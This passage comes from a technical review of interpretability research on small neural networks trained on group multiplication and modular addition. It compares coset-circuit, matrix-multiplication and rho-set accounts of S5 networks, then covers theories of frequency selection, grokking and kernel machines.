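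Over 99.2% of neurons had a lowest score below 1, and most of those scored below 10⁻⁶. These low scores developed during training. For example, one neuron's score for F₂₀ fell from 2.96 after 100,000 steps to less than 0.00001 after 130,000. Storing and multiplying representation matrices would not by itself explain such neurons, because most weighted sums of matrix entries are not constant on any useful coset.

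The researchers then removed the neurons that fit worst. Removing those with scores of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two, but this was a mild test because fewer than 1% of neurons scored that high. When the cutoff was lowered to 10⁻⁵, the median network lost 24 of its 128 neurons, and at least three quarters of the networks still got every answer right. At 10⁻⁷, accuracy collapsed in many networks, although the median network lost 42 neurons and kept 100% accuracy. Neurons that follow cosets very closely evidently do most of the computation.

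### Interventions on the circuit

Stander and colleagues also made three changes to the networks, and each had the effect expected of a coset circuit. Reversing the sign of only the left values should ruin such a circuit, because matching values would no longer cancel. Reversing the signs on both sides should do no harm, because matching values would still cancel. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, because one neuron could then compute what otherwise takes a mirrored pair.

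However, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, these networks can't be using exact cosets. The changes had the same effects:

| Change to the network | S₅ accuracy | S₅ loss | Modulo 53 accuracy | Modulo 53 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
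| Swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse left values only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse right values only | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse both | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Use the absolute value instead of the ReLU | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise centered on 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise centered on −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

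Stander and colleagues think matrix multiplication does not predict the absolute-value result, which is the most striking in the table. Wu and colleagues explain it more simply by splitting each ReLU into x/2 + |x|/2, as Yip and colleagues did for modular addition. If the linear parts cancel across the hidden layer, replacing ReLU with |x| just doubles the logits.

Doubled logits can account for the size of the drop. When a network gives the correct answer a probability near 1 and k wrong answers tie for second place, its loss is about k times e^(−margin). Doubling the margin changes a loss of L to about L²/k. With L = 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ and ten wrong answers in second place, the new loss would be 3.9 × 10⁻¹³. The measured loss is 3.69 × 10⁻¹³, though such a close match is partly luck because the measured losses are averages over 128 networks.

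Swapping the left and right embeddings is even less informative. In S₅, ab and ba usually differ, so any method that depends on the order of the inputs should fail after the swap. Wu and colleagues conclude that the interventions could have refuted the coset account but provide little evidence for it. If one replies that networks modulo 53 use approximate cosets, the interventions would support only the looser claim that the values from the two inputs cancel at the right answer.

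### What each account explains

Since both studies used the same set-up, most of the evidence can be compared directly:

| Finding | Explained by matrix multiplication? | Explained by coset circuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Logits correlate with characters | Yes | Yes |
| The network fails without the components that carry a few representations | Yes | Yes |
| Each neuron uses a single representation | Yes | Only partly |
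| Neurons have nearly constant values on cosets | No | Yes |
| Neurons for the same coset have similar output weights | No | Yes |

Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the embeddings store a representation's matrices or that the hidden layer multiplies them, except for the sign representation. They did find that weights and activations concentrate on a few representations, but they attribute this to the cosets. Bilal Chughtai discussed the project with them as it went on, and they also thank his co-author Neel Nanda for urging them not to "hold back".

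The output weights suggest that the network combines neurons by coset. The output weights of two neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.814. For neurons with related subgroups, such as H₁ and H₂, the average was −0.002, although such neurons often use the same representation.

Stander and colleagues also argue that the two accounts can't be equivalent, because S₅ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations. For example, neurons for one type of ten-element subgroup used either of the two five-dimensional representations, depending on the run. These would be two different circuits under Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm but the same circuit under the coset account.

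The same mismatch is a problem for the coset account. A function that is constant on a subgroup's cosets usually mixes several representations, yet trained neurons use only one. Stander and colleagues observed that the neurons' values on the different cosets made all but one representation cancel out. They could not explain this, but suspected it was related to training's tendency to widen margins.

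### Vectors that the matrices rearrange

Wu and colleagues think both studies described individual neurons correctly but left out how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain what the ReLU neurons compute. The coset account specifies when the left and right values should cancel, but not how large their sum should be when they don't. If the sum were also close to zero for many wrong combinations, the network would perform badly.

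Their proposal uses ρ-sets, where ρ is a representation. A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors, and multiplying them all by any matrix of ρ only rearranges them. The standard representation of S₅ has a ρ-set of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each object. Other groups have ρ-sets that are easier to picture. Wu and colleagues extracted the corners of a tetrahedron for S₄ and those of an icosahedron for A₅ from the weights of trained networks.

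Each neuron in the circuit combines two vectors from the set, u and w, with a third vector v that all the neurons share. The logit for candidate c is

−Σ uᵀρ(c)w · ReLU(uᵀρ(a)v − vᵀρ(b)w),

where the sum runs over all pairs (u, w) from the set. For the standard representation, v is a list of five numbers that add up to zero, one for each middle place. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example with H₁ and H₅ are such a list. That neuron subtracts the number for one middle place from the number for another. The other 24 neurons do the same with the same list, but for other starting places and destinations.

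The circuit works because v is shared. Suppose the left permutation sends a starting place to middle place k. The candidate sends that starting place to some destination, and the right permutation sends some middle place j to the same destination. The candidate is correct for this starting place only if j = k. Apart from a constant that is the same for all candidates, the circuit takes each of the five starting places and subtracts v(k) − v(j) from the candidate's logit if this difference is positive.

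Every gap is zero for the correct answer. If the five numbers in v are all different, a wrong answer has some nonzero gaps. The five gaps still add up to zero because k and j each run through all the middle places, so at least one gap must be positive. A candidate that swaps middle places 1 and 2 has gaps of 2 and −2 and loses 2 points, while one that swaps 1 and 5 has gaps of 8 and −8 and loses 8. No wrong answer loses less than 2, so the margin is 2 for all 14,400 pairs of permutations. The circuit also doesn't need mirrored neurons, because every wrong candidate loses points from at least one neuron that fires.

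Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance, meaning that the logit of a candidate depends only on how it differs from the correct answer, not on which two permutations produced that answer. The sign circuit also has this property, and it uses the output layer's bias, a fixed amount added to each logit. If s and t are the signs of the inputs, the logit for c is sign(c) · (1 − |s − t|), which equals sign(c) · s · t. The two sign neurons provide |s − t| and the bias provides the 1. The coset account omits the bias, although the networks had one.

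### Is this matrix multiplication?

In a complete circuit for the standard representation, the left input enters only through the vector ρ(a)v, which has four numbers instead of the full matrix's 16. The right input also enters through four numbers. The hidden layer then subtracts and applies the ReLU, so it never calculates the matrix product ρ(a)ρ(b), even though the logits depend on the inputs as if it had. This mechanism is closer to the coset account, but the cosets do not guarantee an even margin without the shared vector v.

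The circuit may also help explain why characters fit the logits of S₅ networks so loosely. The standard character gives the same score to all ten candidates that differ from the correct answer by one swap. In the example above, those candidates score between 2 and 8 points below the correct answer, depending on which middle places are swapped. With these values of v, the character explains only about 53% of the variance in the circuit's logits, even though the circuit is always right. That is within the 39% to 85% range that Chughtai and colleagues found in their S₅ perceptrons.

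ρ-sets combine the two earlier findings about single neurons. A function that uses a single representation need not be constant on cosets. The standard character, for example, is not, since it reaches its maximum only at the identity. A function can also be constant on cosets while mixing several representations. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's left or right part uses a single representation and is constant on cosets if and only if it comes from a ρ-set. The cosets are those of the subgroup of permutations whose matrices fix a given vector in the set. For the five vectors of the standard representation, these subgroups are the ones that fix one object.

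The size of the ρ-set may also explain why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation more often than standard-sign. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for standard and ten for standard-sign. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so standard takes at least 25 neurons and standard-sign at least 100. The six-dimensional representation, which none of the 50 networks learned, has a smallest ρ-set of 20 vectors and would need 400 neurons, more than the 128 in Chughtai and colleagues' main network. Wu and colleagues report that, across all the representations of S₅, the smaller a representation's smallest ρ-set, the more often networks learn it.

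### Turning the explanations into proofs

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues tried to turn each one into a short proof that a network is accurate. They trained 100 networks on S₅, each with 128 hidden neurons. For a given network, the proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network that follows the proposed circuit exactly.
2. Calculate a margin that the idealized network is sure to reach.
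3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the margin is larger than that limit. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

Bi-equivariance makes the ρ-set proof faster than testing all 14,400 pairs. The idealized network has the same margin on every pair, so running it on one is enough. The limit in step 3 is calculated from the sizes of the differences between the two sets of weights, without running the network on every pair and comparing every candidate.

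| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Test every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks that fit the description | 91.7% | |
| Cosets, all networks | 0% | |

The average of 50.4% combines two very different groups of networks. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for most of the others.

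Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that networks departed from the circuit in two ways. In some, the vector v differed between neurons. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had found a worse solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs (u, w). Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with a sample of its terms, much as Yip and colleagues found in modular addition. Together the two problems affected 45 of the S₅ networks. They were about as common for S₄, at 48%, and much more common for A₅, at 78%, mostly because of missing pairs.

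The failures make the successes more convincing, because they show that the method does not give good results for every accurate network. In the networks that fit the description, replacing the trained weights with the idealized ones also lowered the loss every time. But the procedure is less automatic than the running times suggest, because the 0.75 seconds do not include the search for each neuron's representation and vectors. The researchers ran that search several times per network and kept the result that gave the best guarantee. Their attempts to prove limits on the loss gave no useful results.

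All of the networks had neurons that followed cosets and used single representations, even though the guarantee for the coset account was 0%. The account leaves many weights undetermined, so the proof had to assume the worst about them, and the resulting error limits were far larger than the margin. To check whether the bias was the cause, Wu and colleagues trained networks without one, but the guarantee was still 0%. They acknowledge that a less pessimistic proof might do better. They didn't construct a separate proof for the matrix account, which leaves open how the ReLU neurons multiply.

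### A conjecture for all groups

McCracken and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that networks trained on any group use exact or approximate cosets, and they cite the coset circuits described by Stander and colleagues as support.

ρ-sets suggest why permutations and modular addition might be related. In addition modulo n, the rotations for one frequency rearrange n evenly spaced points on a circle, so those points are a ρ-set. If n is prime, only the rotation for 0 leaves a point where it is, so every exact coset contains a single number, and the neuron's values change gradually from one number to the next. In S₅, the standard representation has only five vectors in its smallest ρ-set, so 24 permutations share each value.

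The number of neurons a complete circuit needs also differs greatly. For n = 113, a circuit with a neuron for every pair of points would need 12,769 neurons per frequency. A network with 512 neurons can include only a small sample of these pairs, similarly to the concatenating perceptrons when their neurons have independent shifts for a and b.

The conjecture still needs a definition of approximate cosets that works for every group. The definition for modular addition uses a run of equal steps around a circle, but S₅ as a whole has no such circle. Without a precise replacement, almost any gradual pattern of activity might count as an approximate coset.

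Dihedral groups, the rotations and reflections of regular polygons, are a natural next test. Their rotations combine like modular addition, but order matters once reflections are involved. In a 2025 workshop paper, *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues report that the preactivations of perceptrons concentrate on both exact and approximate cosets.

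A 2026 conference paper, *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication*, extends the claim to transformers. It describes clusters of neurons that each correspond to a Cayley graph, a diagram that links each group element to the results of combining it with certain chosen elements. Each cluster narrows the answer to a class of elements, and the output layer adds the results. The paper reports that the number of clusters grows only logarithmically, as in modular addition, and presents this as a step toward proving the conjecture.

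This is useful evidence from a group in which the order of multiplication matters, but it is not a very severe test. Half of a dihedral group's elements are rotations, which form a cyclic group, where approximate cosets already have a clear meaning. The test is also not independent, because the 2026 paper shares an author with the workshop study, according to the *Sihui Wei* page of Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal. A6 and other groups without a large cyclic subgroup would be harder tests.

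Brook reached a more skeptical conclusion about cosets in *How a network learns a finite group*, an informal study posted on the forum LessWrong. Brook trained one-layer transformers on a dihedral group and a dicyclic group, which both have 104 elements and the same character table but have different subgroups. The study then tested whether the networks' activity held more information about which coset contained the product than the representations in use would provide by themselves. In 105 pairs of networks, the activity held no additional information about cosets.

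The post is a first project without peer review, and it tested only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide. The main circuits that Stander and colleagues describe use subgroups that are not normal, such as H₁. The comparison would also have trouble detecting a ρ-set circuit. Each neuron in such a circuit tracks cosets using the entries of a single representation, so the cosets may add no information beyond that representation.

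## Why does training produce these solutions?

A network's random starting weights contain every frequency, but training usually leaves each neuron with only one. For simple networks, theory now explains well why neurons settle on single frequencies. It only partly explains why a particular network ends up with, say, frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 instead of five others.

### A solution written by hand

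Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task. His network has one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, and its neurons square their preactivations instead of applying a ReLU. Each neuron has a frequency, a shift φ for the first input and a shift ψ for the second, and its output weights have the shift φ + ψ. If α, β and γ are the angles of a, b and the candidate c, the neuron adds

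(cos(α + φ) + cos(β + ψ))² · cos(γ + φ + ψ)

to the logit of c. Multiplying this out gives ½cos(α + β − γ), which is the Clock's logit, and several other terms that all still contain φ or ψ. If many neurons have independent random shifts, the other terms average out and only the Clock's logit remains.

The result changes slightly if φ and ψ are equal, as they must be in a network that uses the same weights for both inputs. Two more terms then survive, ¼cos(2α − γ) and ¼cos(2β − γ). When the network uses all frequencies, these terms raise the logits of the candidates 2a and 2b. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the correct answer is 2, and 6 and 5 each get half of its advantage over the other candidates. He and colleagues proved this for quadratic networks in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. The correct answer still always has the highest logit, but these false peaks are the flaw in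 what they call a flawed indicator function.

Gromov also reported that plain gradient descent finds weights of this form, even without weight decay. His work shows that such a solution exists and that training can reach it, but doesn't explain why training would favor it over the other weights that fit the data.

### Why one frequency per neuron?

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) explained these solutions by asking which weights of a given total size produce the largest margin on the worst input pair. They proved that in the best solution, each neuron has a single frequency and the neurons together use all the frequencies. The proof applies to a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer, quadratic neurons and no biases, trained on the complete table.

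They measured total size by cubing the length of each neuron's weights and adding up the cubes, which suits quadratic neurons. Doubling all of a neuron's weights makes its activation four times as large and its output weights twice as large, so its contribution to the logits grows eightfold. The cubed penalty also grows eightfold, so it is the same whether a given contribution comes from one large neuron or several small ones. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares, so its penalty would grow only fourfold, which would favor a few large neurons.

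The average margin, which is the correct answer's lead over the average candidate across all pairs, helps explain why neurons use single frequencies. For each frequency, a neuron's contribution to this margin is proportional to the product of the wave's strengths in its weights for a, its weights for b and its output weights. If a neuron puts everything into one frequency, with strength 1 in each set of weights, the product is 1. If it divides the same total squared strength equally between two frequencies, each strength drops to 0.71 and each product to 0.35. The two products add up to 0.71, so splitting reduces the neuron's contribution by 29%. The contribution is also largest when the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases, which is the pattern researchers find in trained neurons.

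The average margin is the same whichever frequency a neuron has. The worst-case margin can't exceed the average, and it equals the average only if all wrong answers have equal logits. That requires the network to use every frequency at equal strength, as in the example modulo 7, where all three frequencies together left the wrong answers tied.

An experiment by He and colleagues shows how much the extra frequencies help. They built quadratic networks for addition modulo 23 with 128 neurons of fixed size, and varied only the number of frequencies:

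| Frequencies in use | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All 11 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The theorem describes the best possible solution and doesn't show that training finds it. Its prediction that networks learn every frequency also holds for only some trained networks. It holds for perceptrons with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, even though they have ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay, but the transformers of Nanda and colleagues used only three to five frequencies.

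### A race between frequencies

To find out how a neuron arrives at its frequency, He and colleagues followed the weights through training. Their theory covers quadratic networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, trained on the complete table without weight decay. Training moves in infinitesimally small steps and begins from very small random weights. It then proceeds as follows:

1. At first, all logits are close to zero and every candidate has nearly the same probability. Under these conditions, reducing the usual loss is almost the same as increasing the average margin of Morwani and colleagues.
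2. Each neuron's weights then change in a way that depends only on that neuron. Within a neuron, each frequency also develops independently of the others.
3. A frequency grows if its output phase is within 90 degrees of twice its input phase, and shrinks otherwise. (The target is twice the input phase because both inputs share the same weights.)
4. Meanwhile, the two phases rotate toward each other until they are aligned.
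5. The larger a frequency's waves are, the faster they grow, so a small early lead becomes a large one.

If U is the strength of a frequency in the input weights, V its strength in the output weights, and D the angle between the output phase and twice the input phase, the approximate rates of change are

dU/dt = 2nUV cos D,
dV/dt = nU² cos D,
dD/dt = −n(4V + U²/V) sin D.

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its equations for the separate phases give a plus, and its conservation law requires one.)

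Solving these equations for two frequencies shows that a small initial advantage becomes a large one. Suppose each frequency starts with the same strength in the input weights as in the output weights, and both are aligned, but one is 10% stronger. When the stronger one's strength goes to infinity, the weaker one has reached only about nine times its starting strength. If the two are equally strong but one starts 90 degrees out of alignment, that one has grown only about fourfold when the aligned one's strength goes to infinity. Starting 90 degrees out of alignment makes a frequency take about 20% longer to reach this point, which a starting strength about 20% higher would offset. The infinite growth is an artifact, because the approximation fails once the logits are no longer small.

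He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, in which each frequency's ticket is its starting strength and phase. In these equations, no frequency can slow another's growth, although they describe the frequencies as competing. They prove that when all frequencies start equally strong, the one closest to alignment wins with high probability. In a second paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, they prove that when all phases start aligned, the frequency that starts strongest wins. Real starting weights vary in both strength and phase.

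### How well does the theory fit trained networks?

The theory predicts the end state of training well. In the ReLU network that He and colleagues trained modulo 23, each of the 512 neurons had a single dominant frequency, and together they covered all 11 frequencies. When the researchers replaced the ReLU with other functions after training, accuracy stayed at 100% with x² or the absolute value but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with x or x³. This supports the theory's use of quadratic neurons, since the network depends on the part of the ReLU that treats x and −x alike.

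The evidence about which frequency wins in a neuron is weaker. He and colleagues say that the winner typically starts out stronger and better aligned than the others. Their evidence is mainly the history of one neuron, whose winning frequency started out fairly strong and nearly aligned, and a map of different starting points, in which frequencies that started stronger and better aligned were larger after 10,000 steps. It would be more convincing to predict the winner for every neuron from its starting weights and count how many predictions are correct.

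Quadratic networks also differ from ReLU networks in ways that matter for training. He and colleagues found that they often train unstably, because a few neurons with well-aligned phases outgrow the rest. ReLU networks avoided this problem, but their neurons did not keep to a perfectly pure frequency. When a neuron started with only frequency f, traces of 3f and 5f appeared in its input weights, and traces of 2f and 3f in its output weights. According to the theory, the push toward the r-th multiple of f is smaller than the push toward f itself by a factor of about r². (The paper's formal statement limits the output weights to odd multiples, but in its experiment it was the input weights that had only odd ones.)

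### Why do some networks use only a few frequencies?

Because each neuron settles on a frequency independently of the others, the theory predicts that a wide network will learn every frequency. Suppose each of 512 neurons picks one of the 56 frequencies modulo 113 independently and with equal probability. The chance that at least one frequency is missing is about 0.6%. Two such networks would almost always have the same set of frequencies, and the random initialization would affect only which neurons have which frequency.

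He and colleagues' account agrees with Morwani and colleagues' result but gives a different reason for it. Morwani and colleagues' theorem shows that a network must use every frequency to reach the maximum margin. He and colleagues instead attribute the diversity of frequencies to many independent draws, which don't require any neuron to respond to what the others have learned.

The main transformer of Nanda and colleagues also had 512 neurons and was trained modulo 113, but it used only five frequencies, so its neurons can't have been assigned frequencies independently. A learned embedding is an obvious way for neurons to influence each other, because a frequency that becomes strong in the shared embedding becomes strong in every neuron's input. The step in the theory that separates the neurons would then fail.

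McCracken and colleagues observed that a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies. None of the theorems in the 2026 papers explains why, because the proofs about training assume one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer.

Weight decay may be part of the reason. With one-hot inputs, it penalizes the total squared size of the input weights, which can stay the same however many frequencies the network uses. With a learned embedding, the weights acting on the input are the product of two matrices, and penalizing the squares of both has the same effect as penalizing the sum of the product's singular values, which measure its strength in separate directions. If the product's total squared size is fixed, spreading it evenly over 56 frequencies instead of five makes this penalty more than three times as large. A network with a learned embedding would therefore have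 to balance the wider margin from more frequencies against a larger penalty.

This explanation is a conjecture, and it doesn't carry over directly to a second hidden layer, where a ReLU separates the two matrices. Researchers could test it by training networks with learned embeddings at several levels of weight decay, including none, with everything else fixed. If weight decay is responsible, the networks should use more frequencies as weight decay is reduced.

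### From frequencies to matrices

He and colleagues extended their theory to all finite groups, still assuming one-hot inputs, quadratic neurons and training on the complete table. To make the problem manageable, they divided training into two stages. In the first, each neuron's left-input, right-input and output weights can change direction but not length. In the second, the directions stay fixed and only the scale of the output grows.

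During the first stage, training increases a quantity that He and colleagues call energy. Like the average margin, energy is a sum of products of three strengths, but it uses a matrix for each irreducible representation instead of a number for each frequency. Because the lengths are fixed, one representation can now grow only if others shrink. The proof covers every point where training could stop. Training from a random start almost surely avoids all of these points except those where a neuron has a single representation, because the others are either unstable or reachable only from starting weights that have probability zero.

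The theorem applies to an approximate loss that is accurate when the logits are small, and it describes the result of training for infinite time. He and colleagues prove that the approximate and true paths stay close for any fixed length of time if the output scale is small enough, but their bound on the gap grows exponentially with time. Their proof that the trained network answers every pair correctly covers only a class of groups that includes addition with an odd modulus. For groups in which order matters, the evidence for this comes from experiments, including one with a group of 21 elements.

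Stander and colleagues could not explain why each neuron in their permutation networks used a single representation. The theorem helps explain this by showing that training can produce such neurons without any reference to cosets. It also predicts that, for three vectors u, v and w, the left input enters a neuron as uᵀρ(a)v and the right input as vᵀρ(b)w, and that the neuron's output weight for a candidate c is proportional to uᵀρ(c)w. Apart from signs, the neurons in the circuit that Wu and colleagues proposed have this form.

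The theorem doesn't explain the cosets. The energy is the same whichever directions u, v and w point in. But neurons follow cosets only if u and w come from a ρ-set, and the complete circuit needs the same v in every neuron. Something the theory leaves out must select those vectors, perhaps the ReLU, weight decay or the limited number of neurons.

The theory also doesn't reliably predict which representations remain after training. In experiments on the permutations of four objects, He and colleagues found that training favored representations with larger matrices, even though those with smaller matrices can reach a higher energy. Larger matrices have more entries, so they start with a larger share of the random weights, and training amplifies this advantage. By this reasoning, the six-dimensional representation should do very well on S₅, but none of Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks learned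 it. Those networks had ReLU neurons and were trained with weight decay on part of the table. The initial advantage may determine what a neuron learns first but not what the network retains at the end of training.

### What happens during grokking?

Margin maximization is one explanation for why generalization can come so late. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) cites a result by Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) that a network starting with large weights first fits its training examples with nearly fixed features, and that weight decay moves it toward a maximum-margin solution only later. This delay is roughly inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit that produces the same logits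 with smaller weights.

He and colleagues trained their modulo 23 network on 75% of the addition table with weight decay and divided grokking into three stages. In the first, the network memorizes the training examples, and all the frequencies in a neuron grow at different rates. Most neurons already have a main frequency by the end of this stage, and the other frequencies help fit the training examples. In the second, weight decay removes these other frequencies while the main one keeps growing, and accuracy on unseen sums rises quickly. In the third, the loss on the training examples is almost zero, and weight decay slowly cleans up what is left.

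On this account, the memorized solution is a noisy version of the final one, not a separate circuit. Accuracy on unseen sums reached about 70% during memorization, but only because the network treats its two inputs alike, so when it learns 3 + 6 it also learns 6 + 3. It failed completely on pairs whose reverse was also missing from the training set.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan asked whether the features can improve while the training loss stays nearly constant and well above zero. They trained 20 ReLU networks on addition modulo 31, each with 512 neurons and a different random start and training set. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every network got all its training examples right and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same period, accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%.

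The features changed too. The share of the hidden layer's variation that depended only on a + b rose from about 2% to about 11.5%. Even in the maximum-margin solution for quadratic neurons, this share is only 40%, because squaring also produces waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. The researchers also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden activity, using only the training examples. This layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen sums by update 6,500 in every run, but the networks themselves did not reach that accuracy until update 9,631 at the earliest. So the hidden layer contained a usable solution well before the network's own output layer used it.

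Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved that such a period can occur, but their proof covers only specially constructed starting weights and very wide networks. For n = 101, their first theorem requires more than half a million neurons. Their experiments normalized the updates so that the weights moved by a fixed amount however small the gradient was, which makes a flat loss with changing features more likely. Of the 120 networks with three to five hidden layers modulo 31, 117 passed a stricter combined test, but none of the 30 networks with one hidden layer modulo 47, 61 or 101 did.

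All 20 networks in the main experiment moved toward features of the sum by a similar amount. This is limited evidence of convergence, because the measure adds up all frequencies, so two networks with no frequencies in common could have the same score.

### A destination known in advance

For groups, *Grokking as a Subspace Search* identifies, before training begins, which subspaces training should lead to. In a network trained on S₅, each coordinate of the embedding has one value for each of the 120 permutations, so it forms a vector with 120 entries. Each irreducible representation accounts for some of the 120 possible directions. The paper defines the right subspace as all the directions for one or more representations that together distinguish every element of the group. On S₅, the two smallest choices are the standard and standard-sign representations, with 16 directions each.

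Multiplying all left inputs by one group element and all right inputs by another relabels the task without changing its structure. The supporting theorem shows that the only subspaces unchanged by every such relabeling are those made of complete representations. It does not show that training must end in one of these subspaces, so the paper tests whether it does, using ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

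The 20 unmodified networks memorized their training examples within 390 steps, but the median network needed 64,050 steps to generalize. Confining the embeddings to the right subspace reduced the median to 150 steps. Networks whose embeddings were confined only at the start generalized after 240 to 270 steps. Turning the starting embeddings partly toward the subspace shortened the delay by a predictable amount, while turning them toward a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

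Giving a network the right subspace gives it part of the answer, so a speedup is not surprising by itself. Interventions during ordinary training are more informative. Turning the embeddings toward the right subspace shortened the remaining delay by a factor of 2.2 at step 5,000 and 1.4 at step 30,000. The paper also confined embeddings to the wrong representations. With the sign representation alone, accuracy cannot exceed 1/60, because 60 permutations share each sign. Since these networks lack information they need for the answer, their failure is weaker evidence that an unmodified network spends the delay searching.

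The unmodified networks spent much of the delay on the sign representation. At step 10,000, it accounted for 96% of the part of the logits that followed the group's structure. The networks also generalized before they had fully reached the right subspace. When they generalized, the median network had 54.5% of its squared embedding size in that subspace, compared with 13.3% at the start of training and 90.5% at the end.

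### What does the random start decide?

For a prime modulus, symmetry answers part of the question without a theory of training, because relabeling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other. Random starting weights and a random choice of training examples are equally likely before and after the relabeling, and standard training methods treat all the numbers alike. Every frequency from 1 to 56 must therefore be equally likely to appear in a network trained modulo 113, whatever its architecture.

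By the same argument, frequencies 1 and 2 are as likely to occur together as 3 and 6. The argument doesn't determine whether 1 and 2 are as likely as 1 and 3, or how many frequencies a network will have. Those depend on the architecture and the biases of training.

With a composite modulus, relabeling can't turn every frequency into every other. Modulo 91, for example, it can't turn frequency 1 into frequency 7. The theory of He and colleagues still predicts that each neuron is equally likely to settle on any frequency, given an odd modulus and their choice of starting weights. This agrees with the even spread of frequencies that McCracken and colleagues found modulo 91. However, each of their networks used only a few frequencies, which doesn't fit the theory's treatment of neurons as independent.

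On S₅, the standard and standard-sign representations are candidates of equal size, but symmetry doesn't make them equally likely. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, all 20 networks favored the same one, regardless of which was stronger in their starting weights. It was probably the standard representation, because it is the one behind the coset circuits of Stander and colleagues. Random choice would have produced a roughly even split, as in the four S₅ transformers of Chughtai and colleagues. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* leaves the reason open, but it may be that the standard representation needs a much smaller circuit, as Wu and colleagues' neuron counts suggest.

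The starting weights could still change the outcome. When the researchers raised the other representation's initial share of the embedding from about 13% to 15%, the networks learned it in three of ten runs, and at 18% they learned it in all ten. Unless someone deliberately changed the starting weights in this way, the bias of training determined which of the two representations these networks learned. In addition modulo a prime, symmetry rules out any such bias between single frequencies, so which of them a network learns depends on chance.

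## Does the same structure appear in other learners and in language models?

The theories of how neurons settle on frequencies assume a neural network trained by gradient descent only on the group task. Researchers have since found related structure in a learner without neurons, in models that generate images, and in language models trained on ordinary text. The language models share specific periods with one another, unlike small networks trained on modular addition, but base-ten numerals may explain this better than a shared algorithm does.

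### A learner without neurons

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, taught modular arithmetic to kernel machines. A kernel machine answers a new question by comparing it with every training example and combining the results. Its measure of similarity is normally fixed, so it can't learn features. Mallinar and colleagues used a version called a Recursive Feature Machine, which improves the measure by repeating three steps:

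1. Fit the kernel machine exactly to the training examples by solving a set of linear equations.
2. Measure how much its outputs change when each part of the input changes slightly, and average the results into a feature matrix.
3. Use this matrix to stretch the input directions that matter most, then fit again.

On addition modulo 61, the machine got almost every unseen sum wrong for the first eight rounds, and its error on those sums did not fall. Its accuracy on them then jumped to 100%. This looks like grokking, although the training loss was zero in every round and gradient descent did not update any weights.

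Meanwhile, the feature matrix had been changing steadily. The block that relates a to b became circulant, meaning each row is the row above it shifted by one place. (Mallinar and colleagues also use the word for matrices whose rows shift the other way.) Multiplying a wave by a circulant matrix can change its strength and phase but not its frequency, so the matrix handles each frequency separately. The researchers found the same pattern in the first-layer weights of networks with quadratic neurons.

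They also proved that a kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices computes the same function as the angle-adding algorithm with all frequencies. The proof uses the complete table and a separate, hand-chosen matrix for each answer, whereas the trained machine has one matrix and sees only part of the table. The proof also shows only that the two methods give the same outputs, and their steps may differ. For example, if one input is half 1 and half 2 and the other is 3, both methods return half 4 and half 5. A method could get this result by using waves, or by multiplying the entries for every pair a and b and adding each product to the total for a + b.

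The kernel machine needs little structure to learn the task. When Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random circulant matrix, an ordinary kernel machine did better than the recursive one. With the same transformation, neural networks trained on 17.5% of the table reached 100% accuracy on unseen sums within several hundred epochs, while networks with plain one-hot inputs had not done so after 3,000. A random circulant matrix generally contains every frequency, at random strengths. The kernel machines therefore resemble the neural networks in treating frequencies separately, but these results are not evidence that they pick out a few key frequencies as transformers do.

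### Sums drawn as pictures

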